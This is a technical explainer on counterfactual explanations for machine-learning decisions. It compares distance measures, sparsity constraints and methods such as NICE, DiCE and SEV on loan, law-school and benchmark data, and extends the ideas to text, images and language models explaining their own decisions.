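The experiment on law students mentioned earlier shows how different distances behave on real data. The model predicted first-year grades from grade-point average (GPA), score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and race, with 0 meaning average grades. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues searched for the nearest input with a prediction of 0, using three distances: L2 on the raw numbers, L2 after scaling by standard deviation, and L1 scaled by MADs.

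The table shows the GPA and LSAT score in each counterfactual, after a correction to the race values. The student is white in all of them.

| Original GPA, LSAT and race | Original prediction | Unscaled L2 | Scaled L2 | L1 with MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 39.0, white | 0.17 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 3.7, 48.0, white | 0.54 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3.3, 28.0, Black | −0.77 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
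| 2.4, 28.5, Black | −0.83 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 2.7, 18.3, white | −0.57 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Without scaling, the search produced absurd grades, including a GPA of −1.6 and one of 8.4. GPAs span only a few points and LSAT scores span dozens, so a change that is enormous for a GPA is small as a raw number. After scaling, no GPA moved by more than 0.2. (The formula in the paper divides each squared difference by the standard deviation, but dividing by its square, the variance, is what would cancel the units.)

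Under L1, all five GPAs stayed the same. The edits for the three white students changed a single attribute, the LSAT score, while those for the two Black students changed both the LSAT score and race. Race can move only one step, from Black to white, so the LSAT score had to change as well, much as income or debt must for the applicant who can wait only three years.

Race had to be corrected because the data code white as 0 and Black as 1, and the search at first treated race as an ordinary number. Under unscaled L2, it returned race values of 0.3, 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 and −1.0 for the five students, none of which corresponds to a race in the data. Capping the values between 0 and 1 would have removed the negative values but still allowed fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice for each student, once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the nearer result.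 The number of runs doubles with each additional two-valued attribute, so ten such attributes would require 1,024 runs per student.

Both Black students' edits changed their race to white whichever of the three distances was used, a sign that their predictions depended on race. No white student's edit changed race in the corrected results, but race may still have affected their predictions. Before the correction, the second student's edit under unscaled L2 moved race to 0.9 and barely changed the GPA or LSAT score. Changing this white student's race to Black, with another slight adjustment, would probably have been a far smaller edit than lowering the GPA to −1.6. The search seems to have missed this edit, and the student's prediction probably depended on race too.

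### When a small edit explains nothing

A loan applicant can still read an edit that spreads a change over three attributes, but in a model with thousands of attributes, the same tendency can produce an edit that nobody would notice. Suppose an image classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, which ranges from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.01 and adds up the results, and an image is two points short of a different label. Brightening every pixel by 0.02 adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2 points. The L2 size of this edit is √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. Gaining the same two points from one pixel would require raising its brightness by 200, which is impossible and would be a hundred times as large under L2.

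An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Searching for an adversarial example is nearly the same as searching for a counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that, for a linear approximation of a model and with certain settings, the counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues returns the same edit as two well-known attack methods.

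They also used real data about income and criminal defendants to check whether counterfactual and adversarial edits gave the same ranking of the attributes. For methods of the same type, the average rank correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings. All of these experiments used L2 and allowed every attribute to change, so the overlap may be smaller for L1 searches or for searches limited to changes a person can make.

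Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples come from similar searches, but Wachter and colleagues suggest two differences that may explain why we treat one as an explanation and the other as a trick. Work on adversarial examples mostly used distances that favor tiny changes to many variables, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that neither difference is sufficient. They cite experiments by Su and colleagues in which changing a single pixel made a network mislabel most images. These edits are as sparse as possible, yet they explain nothing to a person looking at the picture. Adversarial images are also possible in the real world, since they can still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the attributes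 mean. People understand what an income is and why it might matter for a loan, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing to them.

Even a small edit to one meaningful attribute can be easy to understand and still exploit a flaw in the model. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines an applicant who gets a loan by reporting two more pets than she has. Freiesleben therefore counts an altered case as an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it, whereas a counterfactual can be a case that the model classifies correctly. A classifier that never made mistakes would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since a picture of a 3 could be changed until it really was a 9.

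This criterion is harder to apply to loans than to pictures of digits. Browne and Swift point out that when an institution uses a prediction to make a decision, there may be no independent fact about which decision was correct. A bank can still ask whether the edited applicant would be more likely to repay. Two extra pets presumably wouldn't make repayment more likely, so the edit is bad advice. But it would be very useful to someone contesting the decision, because it shows that the model relies on something irrelevant.

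### Distances that account for related attributes

Freiesleben also argues that a poorly chosen distance can break the relationships between attributes and lead the search to inputs unlike those the model was trained on, where its outputs are less reliable. One remedy is to use a distance that accounts for those relationships, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a change as smaller if it follows the correlations in the data.

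Suppose income and years in the job have a correlation of 0.5, and the designer measures both in standard deviations. Raising only one of them by one standard deviation has a Mahalanobis size of 1.15. Raising both by one standard deviation has the same size, because people who have been in a job longer tend to earn more. Raising one and lowering the other by one standard deviation has a size of 2. Under ordinary L2, each of these two-attribute edits would have a size of 1.41.

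*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (Williams, Katakkar and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear model to show that a search based on Euclidean distance can place almost all counterfactuals where there are practically no data. The paper proposes treating the original person and the counterfactual as two related draws from the same population. The designer sets how closely related they are, from identical to unrelated.

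Distances of this kind make an edit more realistic but give no particular reason to change only one attribute. If attributes usually move together, changing one and holding the rest still may even count as a larger edit than changing several. Attributes can also be correlated without one causing the other, so the applicant can't tell from a realistic combination of income and years in her job whether staying there would raise her pay.

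### Testing whether the result depends on the distance

According to a catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research center for AI, the choice of distance significantly affects the results. A designer can test how much it matters in a particular case by rerunning the search with the same person and model, changing only the distance.

*FOCUS* (Lucic, Oosterhuis and colleagues, 2019) compares explanations under four distance measures for one person in a credit dataset, using a model made up of many decision trees. With L1, the explanation made large changes to two attributes: a credit score and the share of available credit in use. With L2, it made smaller changes to several attributes. Explanations using Mahalanobis distance and cosine distance, which penalizes changes to the proportions between attributes, each changed almost all the attributes. One of these two explanations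 raised the share of the person's accounts that carried a balance and the other lowered it, although both edits were valid.

Existing software makes such a comparison fairly easy. *counterfactuals* (2023), an R package, lets users replace Gower's distance with their own function in three of its methods, and its documentation gives L0 as an example. A useful comparison would include at least L1 and L2, each scaled in more than one way. It should also cover many applicants, since one person's result may be unusual, and record how often the same attributes change in the same direction.

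Two further checks can separate the effect of the distance from mistakes in the search. The first is to change a unit, for instance from years to months, and recalculate the scales. If the result changes, the scaling is wrong. The second is to measure every edit with every distance. The edit found under L1 should be at least as small under L1 as the edits found under the other distances. If one of those is smaller, the search failed to find the nearest counterfactual, as it probably did for the second law student.

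In the loan model, the smallest edit depends on the choice of distance. It is four more years in the job under L1, a doubled income under Gower's distance and a mixture of the two under L2. The bank can truthfully tell the applicant that four more years would have been enough. If it calls this the smallest change that would have got her the loan, it also has to say how it measured size.

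## Limit the number of attributes that change

Minimizing a distance such as L1 tends to produce sparse edits but doesn't guarantee them, so a designer who wants an explanation to mention only one or two attributes has to add that limit to the search. Several methods do this, but most can miss the sparsest edit.

### Charging for each change

The mildest way is to add a penalty for changed attributes to the quantity that the search minimizes. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, do this in a method meant for situations where every query to the model costs money. Their search minimizes

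distance + λ × |f(x′) − 0.5| + β × sparsity term + plausibility term,

where f(x′) is the model's estimated probability of approval and 0.5 is the decision boundary. As in the method of Wachter and colleagues, λ rises until the edit reaches the boundary. The designer chooses β, which acts as a price per change.

In the loan model, the applicant needs two points. Suppose the designer measures distance with L2, using the scales from the previous section, and adds a penalty of β for each changed attribute. The table gives the distance plus penalty for the best edit that changes three, two or one attributes.

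| Attributes changed | L2 size | Total, β = 0.10 | Total, β = 0.18 | Total, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt and years | 1.63 | **1.93** | 2.17 | 2.38 |
| Years and either income or debt | 1.79 | 1.99 | **2.15** | 2.29 |
| Years | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.18 | **2.25** |

A small increase in β is enough to reduce the number of changed attributes from three to one, but the same β can affect someone else differently. For an applicant who is four points short, all the L2 sizes double, and with β at 0.25 the edit with the lowest penalized size changes all three attributes. A penalty therefore makes sparse edits more likely but doesn't guarantee one for any particular person.

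Guerrero and Rojas treat plausibility more strictly. They discard any candidate that is too isolated from the training data, even if it is close to the original and changes few attributes. If sparsity and plausibility conflict, their search allows somewhat more attributes to change so that the edit stays realistic.

### Setting a firm limit

To guarantee that an edit changes no more than three attributes, a program can try every attribute alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stop at the first valid edit. If it also tries every value each attribute could take, it can't miss the sparsest edit. Twenty attributes form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. When each word counts as an attribute, it is common to have 10,000 attributes, which form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

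In *Introducing User Feedback-based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)*, Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo use separate procedures for changing one, two and three attributes. The user first states how far each attribute may move. The method then uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about another, to choose which attributes to change. In tests on five datasets, its edits changed fewer attributes and stayed closer to the original values than those of two well-known methods, one by Ustun and colleagues.

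Whether a sparse edit exists can depend on the user's ranges. Suppose the loan applicant could earn up to $15,000 more, repay up to $5,000 and wait up to three years. These changes are worth at most 0.75, 0.5 and 1.5 points, so no single change gives her the two points she needs. She could reach two points by waiting three years and either repaying $5,000 or earning $10,000 more. She would therefore get no explanation if the limit were one attribute, but a limit of two would allow either option.

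### Undoing unnecessary changes

A program can also search without limiting how many attributes change, then undo the changes that the edit doesn't need, a step called backward selection. DiCE, a popular tool by Ramaravind Mothilal and colleagues that generates sets of different edits, works this way, according to *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

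Suppose a search finds that the loan applicant would be approved if she earned $30,000 more, repaid $5,000 and stayed in her job two more years. These changes would give her a score of 1, which is more than she needs. Without the repayment she would still score 0.5, which is enough, so the program drops it. Also dropping the two years would lower her score to −0.5, and dropping the raise instead would lower it to −1, so the program keeps both.

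The simplified edit changes two attributes, although four more years in the job would have been enough alone. The program can't find that edit because it only cancels changes and never enlarges one to make up for another. The result also depends on the order in which it cancels them. If it had cancelled the two years first, she would have scored exactly 0, and the final edit would have been the raise and the repayment.

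### Removing the strongest evidence first

SEDC, the method Martens and Provost developed to explain how a model classifies documents, starts with no changes and adds them to build an edit. It suits data in which each case has only a few active features out of a great many, such as the words on a page or the movies someone has watched. *A Comparison of Instance-level Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Sam, a user whom a model classifies as male. The explanation is that the model would not have classified him as male if he hadn't watched *Die Hard*, *Taxi Driver* and *Mission Impossible*.

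The program uses best-first search, which starts by testing the removal of each active feature separately. If no single removal changes the classification, it continues from the removal that moved the score furthest toward the other class and tries removing a second feature. In a linear model, each feature contributes a fixed amount whatever the others are, so removing the features with the largest contributions first always gives the smallest possible set.

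This guarantee does not hold for other models. Under the "both" rule described earlier, changing only the applicant's income or only her debt makes no difference, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. Ramon and colleagues found that with some nonlinear models, removing any single feature left the score unchanged, and the program had to pick one at random.

In tests on 13 datasets of text and online behavior, with at most 30 feature removals and 50 rounds of search, SEDC explained 99 percent of predictions by linear models on average, but only 89 percent of those by nonlinear models. For a nonlinear model that used Facebook likes to predict gender, it explained 70 percent. An alternative that first ranked all active features by estimated importance, then removed them in that order, explained 94 percent.

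When the methods found an explanation, it was usually short. With linear models, SEDC removed a median of one to three features on every dataset, including one where people had 229 active features on average. These medians cover only the cases that all the methods could explain, so they leave out many of the hardest cases.

### Copying values from a similar case

NICE, the algorithm by Brughmans and colleagues, takes its new values from a real person who got the other decision. Suppose the nearest such person to the loan applicant earns $55,000, owes $5,000 and has held the same job for five years. This neighbor scores 0.75, was approved for a loan and repaid it. NICE tries copying each of the neighbor's values, keeps the one that raises the applicant's score most, and repeats.

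| Round | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $40,000 | $10,000 | 2 | −2 | Rejected |
| 1 | **$55,000** | $10,000 | 2 | −1.25 | Rejected |
| 1 | $40,000 | **$5,000** | 2 | −1.5 | Rejected |
| 1 | $40,000 | $10,000 | **5** | −0.5 | Rejected, but highest score, so kept |
| 2 | **$55,000** | $10,000 | 5 | 0.25 | Approved, highest score, so returned |
| 2 | $40,000 | **$5,000** | 5 | 0 | Approved |

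The result changes two attributes. Six years in the job would have been enough alone, but the program never tries that value because the neighbor has only five. The result also requires more income than necessary, since $50,000 would be enough once she has five years in the job. The advantage is that every value in the edit comes from a real applicant.

This version of NICE optimizes for sparsity. Another optimizes for proximity by choosing the value that adds the most points per unit of distance. If it divides each change by the ranges used earlier for Gower's distance, it copies income first, because income adds 25 points per unit, compared with 20 for years and 10 for debt. It then copies the years, which produces the same edit.

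A third version uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress cases and rebuild them, to make edits more plausible. The network tends to rebuild unusual cases badly, so a large error suggests that an edit is unrealistic. At each step, the program multiplies the gain in score by the reduction in this error. The fourth version skips the search and returns the neighbor unchanged.

Brughmans and colleagues illustrate all four with a woman of 52 who works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains. A model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year. The sparsity and proximity versions change only her capital gains, to $5,178. The plausibility version also raises her age to 54, and the unchanged neighbor has both of these differences and works 50 hours a week. A woman of 52 with such gains is hardly less believable than one of 54, although people with capital gains tend to be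 older. The change in age therefore improves a measure of plausibility without obviously making the explanation better.

### How often one attribute is enough

Sun, Chen and colleagues measure how sparse an explanation can be with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), the fewest attributes that a program must set to reference values to reverse a decision. The reference values describe a typical case, for example one with average numbers and the most common categories. If replacing a rejected applicant's credit history with the typical one would get her approved, her SEV is 1. The program tries single attributes first, then pairs, and so on. This exhaustive search is manageable because each attribute has only one possible new value.

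A follow-up paper, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024), reports average SEVs for seven datasets, using the typical member of the opposite class as the reference. It doesn't give the share of people for whom one attribute was enough, but we can calculate a minimum from the average. Nobody has an SEV below 1, and anyone who needs more than one attribute has an SEV of at least 2, so the share who need only one is at least 2 minus the average. If the average is 1.18, for instance, at least 82 percent of people need only one.

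| Dataset and prediction | Logistic regression | Neural network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, death in hospital | 1.16 (84%) | 1.18 (82%) | 1.18 (82%) |
| Adult, income above $50,000 | 1.18 (82%) | 1.27 (73%) | 1.23 (77%) |
| COMPAS, reoffending | 1.26 (74%) | 1.35 (65%) | 1.15 (85%) |
| German Credit, default | 1.51 (49%) | 1.60 (40%) | 1.39 (61%) |
| Diabetes, return to hospital | 1.63 (37%) | 1.69 (31%) | 1.39 (61%) |
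| Headlines, sharing a news story | 1.98 (2%) | 2.03 | 1.82 (18%) |
| FICO, serious late payment | 2.76 | 2.70 | 3.58 |

*Average SEV, with the minimum share of people who needed only one attribute in parentheses. Where the average is above 2, it sets no minimum.*

Changing one attribute was enough for most people in the first three datasets, whichever model made the prediction. In German Credit, one change was often enough, but in the other credit dataset, FICO, which comes from applications for home equity credit, people needed about three on average. A lender therefore can't assume that single-attribute explanations will be available and has to measure how often they are for its own model.

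The first SEV paper also counts in the opposite direction, starting from the typical case and finding how many of a person's own values are enough to produce that person's decision. In the FICO data, the average was between 1.0 and 1.3. One bad value was usually enough to turn a typical applicant into a risky one, but it took about three changes to turn a risky applicant into a safe one. In these data, a single attribute works better for explaining a rejection than for reversing it. The pattern was reversed in the hospital data, where it took more than four of a patient's values to make the model predict that a typical patient would die, but resetting one value was usually enough to reverse such a prediction.

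A designer can also retrain the model so that more decisions have sparse explanations. Sun and colleagues did this by penalizing the model during training for decisions that no single attribute could reverse. For logistic regression on the FICO data, the average SEV fell from 2.76 to 1.14, while accuracy fell from 71 to 68 percent. For boosted trees, it fell from 3.58 to 1.84, and accuracy from 73 to 69 percent. Sun and colleagues consider such losses negligible, but a lender may not. Retraining also changes who gets a loan, and shorter explanations are a weak reason to do that.

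### Why the reference matters

The loan applicant's SEV can be 1 or 3, depending on the reference. Applicants who only just pass earn $50,000, owe $2,000 and have 3.4 years in their job on average. Setting her income, debt or years to these values adds 0.5, 0.8 or 0.7 points respectively. She needs all three changes to gain two points, so her SEV is 3. Suppose approved applicants as a whole earn $90,000, owe $5,000 and have seven years in their job on average. With this reference, changing either her income or her years in the job would be enough, so her SEV is 1.

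The same thing happens with real data. When Sun, Wang and Rudin moved the reference closer to the decision boundary for logistic regression on the FICO data, the average SEV rose from 2.76 to 4.95. A distant reference makes explanations sparser by requiring larger changes. In the paper's example, an SEV explanation for a 21-year-old might call for 15 years of credit history instead of three. That is a single change, but it would mean having had credit since the age of six.

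To avoid such advice, they divide the opposite class into groups of similar cases and use the center of the nearest group as the reference. For boosted trees on the FICO data, this reduced the average SEV from 3.58 to 2.06. For logistic regression on the Adult data, the SEV rose slightly, from 1.18 to 1.34, but the typical size of the largest change fell from 22.6 standard deviations to 2.9. Anyone who reports an SEV should therefore say which reference it uses and how large the changes are.

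### What sparsity costs

Brughmans and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison of sparsity, proximity and plausibility covered here. They tested ten methods on 40 datasets, explaining 200 predictions by a neural network and 200 by a random forest (a collection of decision trees) for each dataset. For every prediction, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 10 and gave the worst rank to any method that found no valid edit.

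The comparison also included four methods besides SEDC, DiCE and the four versions of NICE. The What-If Tool returns the nearest differently classified case, much like NICE without a search. Keane and Smyth's method changes at most two attributes. CFproto steers edits toward typical cases, and GeCo improves a population of candidate edits by combining and altering them. The table shows the results for the neural networks.

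| Method | Valid edit found | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, for sparsity | 100% | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 |
| NICE, for proximity | 100% | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 |
| NICE, for plausibility | 100% | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 |
| NICE, neighbor unchanged | 100% | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 |
| What-If Tool | 100% | 5.33 | 5.34 | 3.11 |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 |
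| DiCE | 70.1% | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 |
| CFproto | 76.7% | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 |
| Keane and Smyth | 62.7% | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 7.43 | 7.95 | 6.09 |

The conflict between plausibility and small edits is clearest among the versions of NICE, which start from the same neighbor and always find an edit. Returning the neighbor unchanged gave the most plausible edits but ranked far worse for sparsity and proximity. Optimizing for sparsity had the opposite effect. Measuring plausibility by autoencoder error may understate the difference, and it favors the version of NICE that optimizes for that error. When Brughmans and colleagues instead measured the distance to the five nearest real cases, the unchanged neighbor had an average rank of 1.92 and the sparsity version 3.86 (lower is better).

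They also checked whether an edit found for the neural network would work on the random forest trained on the same data. The unchanged neighbor worked in 94 percent of cases, but the sparse version in only 68 percent. A sparse edit often depends on details of one model.

Still, sparse edits need not be less plausible than edits from other methods. The sparsity version of NICE had a better plausibility rank than every method outside the NICE family except the What-If Tool. This is partly because most of the others often found no edit and got the worst rank when that happened, but copying values from a real case probably helps too. The ranks don't measure how much better one method did than another.

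Sparsity and proximity hardly conflict in this benchmark. Their ranks correlated at 0.76 to 0.85, depending on the model and the distance measure. However, six of the ten methods take their new values from real cases, and copying fewer of those values automatically keeps an edit closer to the original.

The conflict between making small changes and changing few attributes is sharper for methods that can move attributes freely. Sun and colleagues report in their follow-up that, for logistic regression on the FICO data, the method of Wachter and colleagues changed all 23 attributes, with the largest change averaging 0.01 on a standardized scale. DiCE changed 3.3 attributes on average, with a largest change of 1.15, and the SEV method changed 2.8, with a largest change of 1.81. The 0.01 figure may be too low, because changes that small could reverse only decisions very close to the boundary.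 The pattern is still expected, because a search that may change only a few attributes has to move them further.

### Signs that the limit is too strict

Limiting how many attributes can change sometimes leaves the search with no valid edit. Brughmans and colleagues programmed their own version of Keane and Smyth's method, which changes at most two attributes. It found a valid edit for 62.7 percent of predictions by neural networks and 48.3 percent of those by random forests. Barring some attributes can have the same effect. When the first SEV paper barred age and gender from explanations of a linear model's predictions about reoffending, no edit existed for 34 percent of the people the model classified as likely to reoffend.

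Averaging sparsity over only the edits that a method finds makes a strict limit look better than it is, so the average should be reported with the share of people left without an explanation. These people should also learn which limit caused the failure, since "no single change would have been enough" means something very different from "nothing would have been enough."

A strict limit can also push an attribute to an extreme, like the doubled income in the loan model. But methods without a strict limit can produce extreme values too. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe a 23-year-old man with one juvenile crime on his record. A model predicted that he would reoffend, but classified him as unlikely to reoffend when DiCE raised his juvenile crimes to five. For a 19-year-old, DiCE raised juvenile crimes from three to seven and juvenile misdemeanors from two to eleven.

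Sun and colleagues call these explanations nonsensical, and they are nonsensical as advice. But both edits are valid, so the model does predict lower risk for a longer criminal record in these cases, perhaps because its training data included few people with such records. A simple check is to flag any edited value that lies outside the range of most real cases or moves in a direction that makes no sense.

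That check misses edits in which every value is ordinary but the combination is not. Many people are 21, and many have 15 years of credit history, but no 21-year-old does. To catch such edits, a designer has to compare the whole edited case with real ones, for instance by measuring its distance to its nearest neighbors. If it is too far away, the usual remedy is to change more attributes. The follow-up SEV paper does this by setting further attributes to their reference values until the edited case resembles enough real ones, though the paper notes that deciding when to stop is hard.

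## Apply the limits to text, images and explanations that a language model writes itself

We can measure an edit to a loan application by counting the columns it changes. Letters and photographs have no columns, so a designer who wants to limit an edit to one attribute must first decide whether an attribute is a word, a phrase, a concept or a visible property such as a smile. An edit that is as small as possible by one of these counts can be large by another.

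### What counts as one change in a text

Words are the easiest unit to count, and word-removal searches such as SEDC rely on them, but one word can convey several facts. Suppose a language model screens loan applications and rejects one that includes the sentence "I am a widow and rent an apartment." Replacing "widow" with "bachelor" changes one word but also changes the applicant's sex, marital history and probable age. If the model now approves the loan, the applicant can't tell which of these mattered. Replacing "widow" with "widower" would better isolate the effect of sex.

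Changing a single fact can also take several words. An editor who wants to change only the applicant's sex in "She says her brother will guarantee her loan" has to replace "she" and both instances of "her." For an explanation, it is usually more useful to count this as one changed concept than as three changed words.

It often takes several edits to find out which concept a change in wording stands for. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran such tests on ordinary requests to language models. In one, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code that picks a random number. The code names its two inputs "max" and "min," but with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b," the error occurred once in 30. That edit alone could mean that the word "max" causes the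 error. In further tests, "upper" and "lower" also triggered it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the error depended on whether the names suggested a range.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can get different answers. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared how often a behavior occurred with and without an edit. They counted the edit as effective if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed by 15 points or less. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behavior too unstable to explain, such as a heroine's name switching from Sarah to Anna after slight changes to the prompt.

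Some texts contain numbers that work much like columns in a table. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave language models medical exam questions and asked them for the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. One question asks for a dose of heparin, a blood thinner, for a man who weighs 50 kg. The correct dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. Changing his weight to 100 kg doubled it to 3,000 units, the target answer. In a question about a man with an inflamed bowel, a model changed only the patient's sex. That edit was just as sparse, but the answer stayed the same.

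Limiting an edit to one concept has the same drawback as limiting it to one column. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that changing one concept at a time can't reveal how concepts interact, as income and debt do under the bank's "both" rule. They instead compare real cases that differ in up to two attributes.

### Edit distance and semantic similarity

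Edit distance is the number of words or characters that someone would have to replace, insert or delete to turn one text into another. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, convert it into a score:

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

One of their examples is the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." A language model asked to make it positive wrote "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." This replaces four words and deletes three. The longer text has 11 words, so closeness is 1 − 7/11 = 0.36. A second version, "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience," replaces only three words and scores 0.73.

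Semantic similarity compares meanings instead. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers, and then measures how closely the two lists align. The two measures can give different results, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning with a one-word edit, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

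Kalyvas and colleagues found such a gap between two tasks, judging whether movie reviews were positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (for instance, "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" from "An animal is running outside"). With a basic prompt, the largest model kept about the same share of the text in both tasks (closeness 0.78 and 0.77), but semantic similarity was 0.97 for reviews and 0.72 for sentence pairs. Edits to reviews could often just replace words of praise or criticism, while edits to sentence pairs more often had to change who was involved or what they did.

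An edit can change something important even when the similarity is 0.97, since the model classified most of these reviews differently afterward. The score presumably stayed high because each review was still about the same movie. It is safer to report both measures and to show readers the original next to the edited text.

### Keeping an edit to an image local

The smallest unit of a photograph is the pixel, but a search over pixels can end in an adversarial example, so recent methods try to confine the change to a visible part of the picture. Many use a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures. These methods add noise to the original photograph, then remove it in small steps, steering each step toward the desired class. Without further limits, this process can alter the whole picture.

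*Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes two common limits on image edits. One is an L1 penalty on pixel differences. The other, RePaint, resets parts of the edited image to the original pixels.

A third approach is to limit which pixels the program may change. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) allows changes mainly to the pixels that most affect the classifier's output. It uses the top 5 percent for edits to a smile and the top 10 percent for apparent age. The program selects these pixels again at every step, because a mouth changes shape as it begins to smile. When the researchers fixed the region in advance, the program distorted the corner of the mouth. The method in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (2025) does fix the region in advance, choosing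 the smallest area that seems to need changing.

An edit confined to a small region of an image may still change the wrong part. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticizes an earlier method for replacing parts of a picture with similar parts of another without checking that those parts are relevant to the object in question. Changing someone's hair color, on the other hand, affects a large area but only one property.

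*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) uses concepts as the unit of change. Its image generator contains a layer of human-readable concepts that a user can switch on or off, and a mask limits which parts of the image change. Other researchers count the changed properties after the edit. For faces, they can use a second classifier that recognizes 40 properties, such as smiling or blond hair, but this count misses changes to any other property.

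Bender and colleagues argue that it is more important to change few meaningful properties than to make the smallest change. If a face is on the border between smiling and serious, faint adjustments to unrelated pixels can change the classification. A clear change to the mouth alone is larger but easier to understand.

They also checked whether edits relied on quirks of a particular classifier, by training a second model to imitate it and testing the edits on both. One classifier had learned to detect smiles from photos in which a copyright tag tended to appear with one of the two classes. DiME, an earlier method, reversed this classifier's decision for 88.5 percent of images, but only 12.4 percent of those edits also worked on the second model. The researchers' own method, which smooths out local quirks, reversed the decision for 94 percent of images, and all of those edits also worked on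 the second model.

Their experiments give some support to sparse edits for finding faults in a model. On a set of artificial images, a simulated user used the edits to correct the training data, which eliminated 93 percent of the classifier's errors when the method kept edits sparse and 69 percent when it didn't. But a single sparse edit can miss a fault. One classifier stopped labeling a person blond if the method darkened the hair, and also if it added a beard. The beard edit suggests that the classifier associates blond hair with women, which the darker hair alone would not have shown.

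### Language models that explain their own decisions

A language model can write its own counterfactual explanations, so nobody has to build a search to find them. But to do this well, it must predict its answer to a question it hasn't yet received. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, which Harry Mayne and six colleagues published in September 2025, tests whether models can make this prediction.

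The researchers built three small datasets that contain every combination of values for a few attributes. The first has 1,920 people who differ in age and level of education, and a model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000. The second has 1,600 houses that differ in area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and a model predicts whether each costs more than $1.5 million. The third has 1,936 patients who differ in age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and a model predicts whether each has heart disease. Seven models classified every case: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3.

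Each model then had to edit every case so that its own answer would change. To check whether the edit worked, the researchers gave the model the edited values in a separate conversation, where its original prediction couldn't influence the new one.

Since they had each model's answer to every possible case, they could also find the nearest valid counterfactual. Excess distance is how much farther the model's edit went than necessary:

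excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x\*)

Here x is the original case, x′ is the model's edit and x\* is the nearest valid counterfactual. The researchers used Gower's distance, which is 1 for two cases at opposite extremes of the data. In the loan example, the nearest valid edit by this measure doubles the applicant's income and has a distance of 0.027. If a model's edit raised her income to $200,000, the distance would be 0.107 and the excess distance would be 0.08.

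The table averages the seven models' results. An exact match means that the model found a nearest valid counterfactual.

| Task | Request | Valid | Excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any edit | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest edit | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any edit | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.04% |
| House prices | Smallest edit | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
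| Heart disease | Any edit | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Smallest edit | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

With no limit on size, the models nearly always wrote a valid edit but changed much more than necessary. All of o3's edits were valid, but they overshot by an average of 0.16 of the data's span on the income task, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked to edit a house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time. Such an answer is correct but shows almost nothing about where the model's prediction changes.

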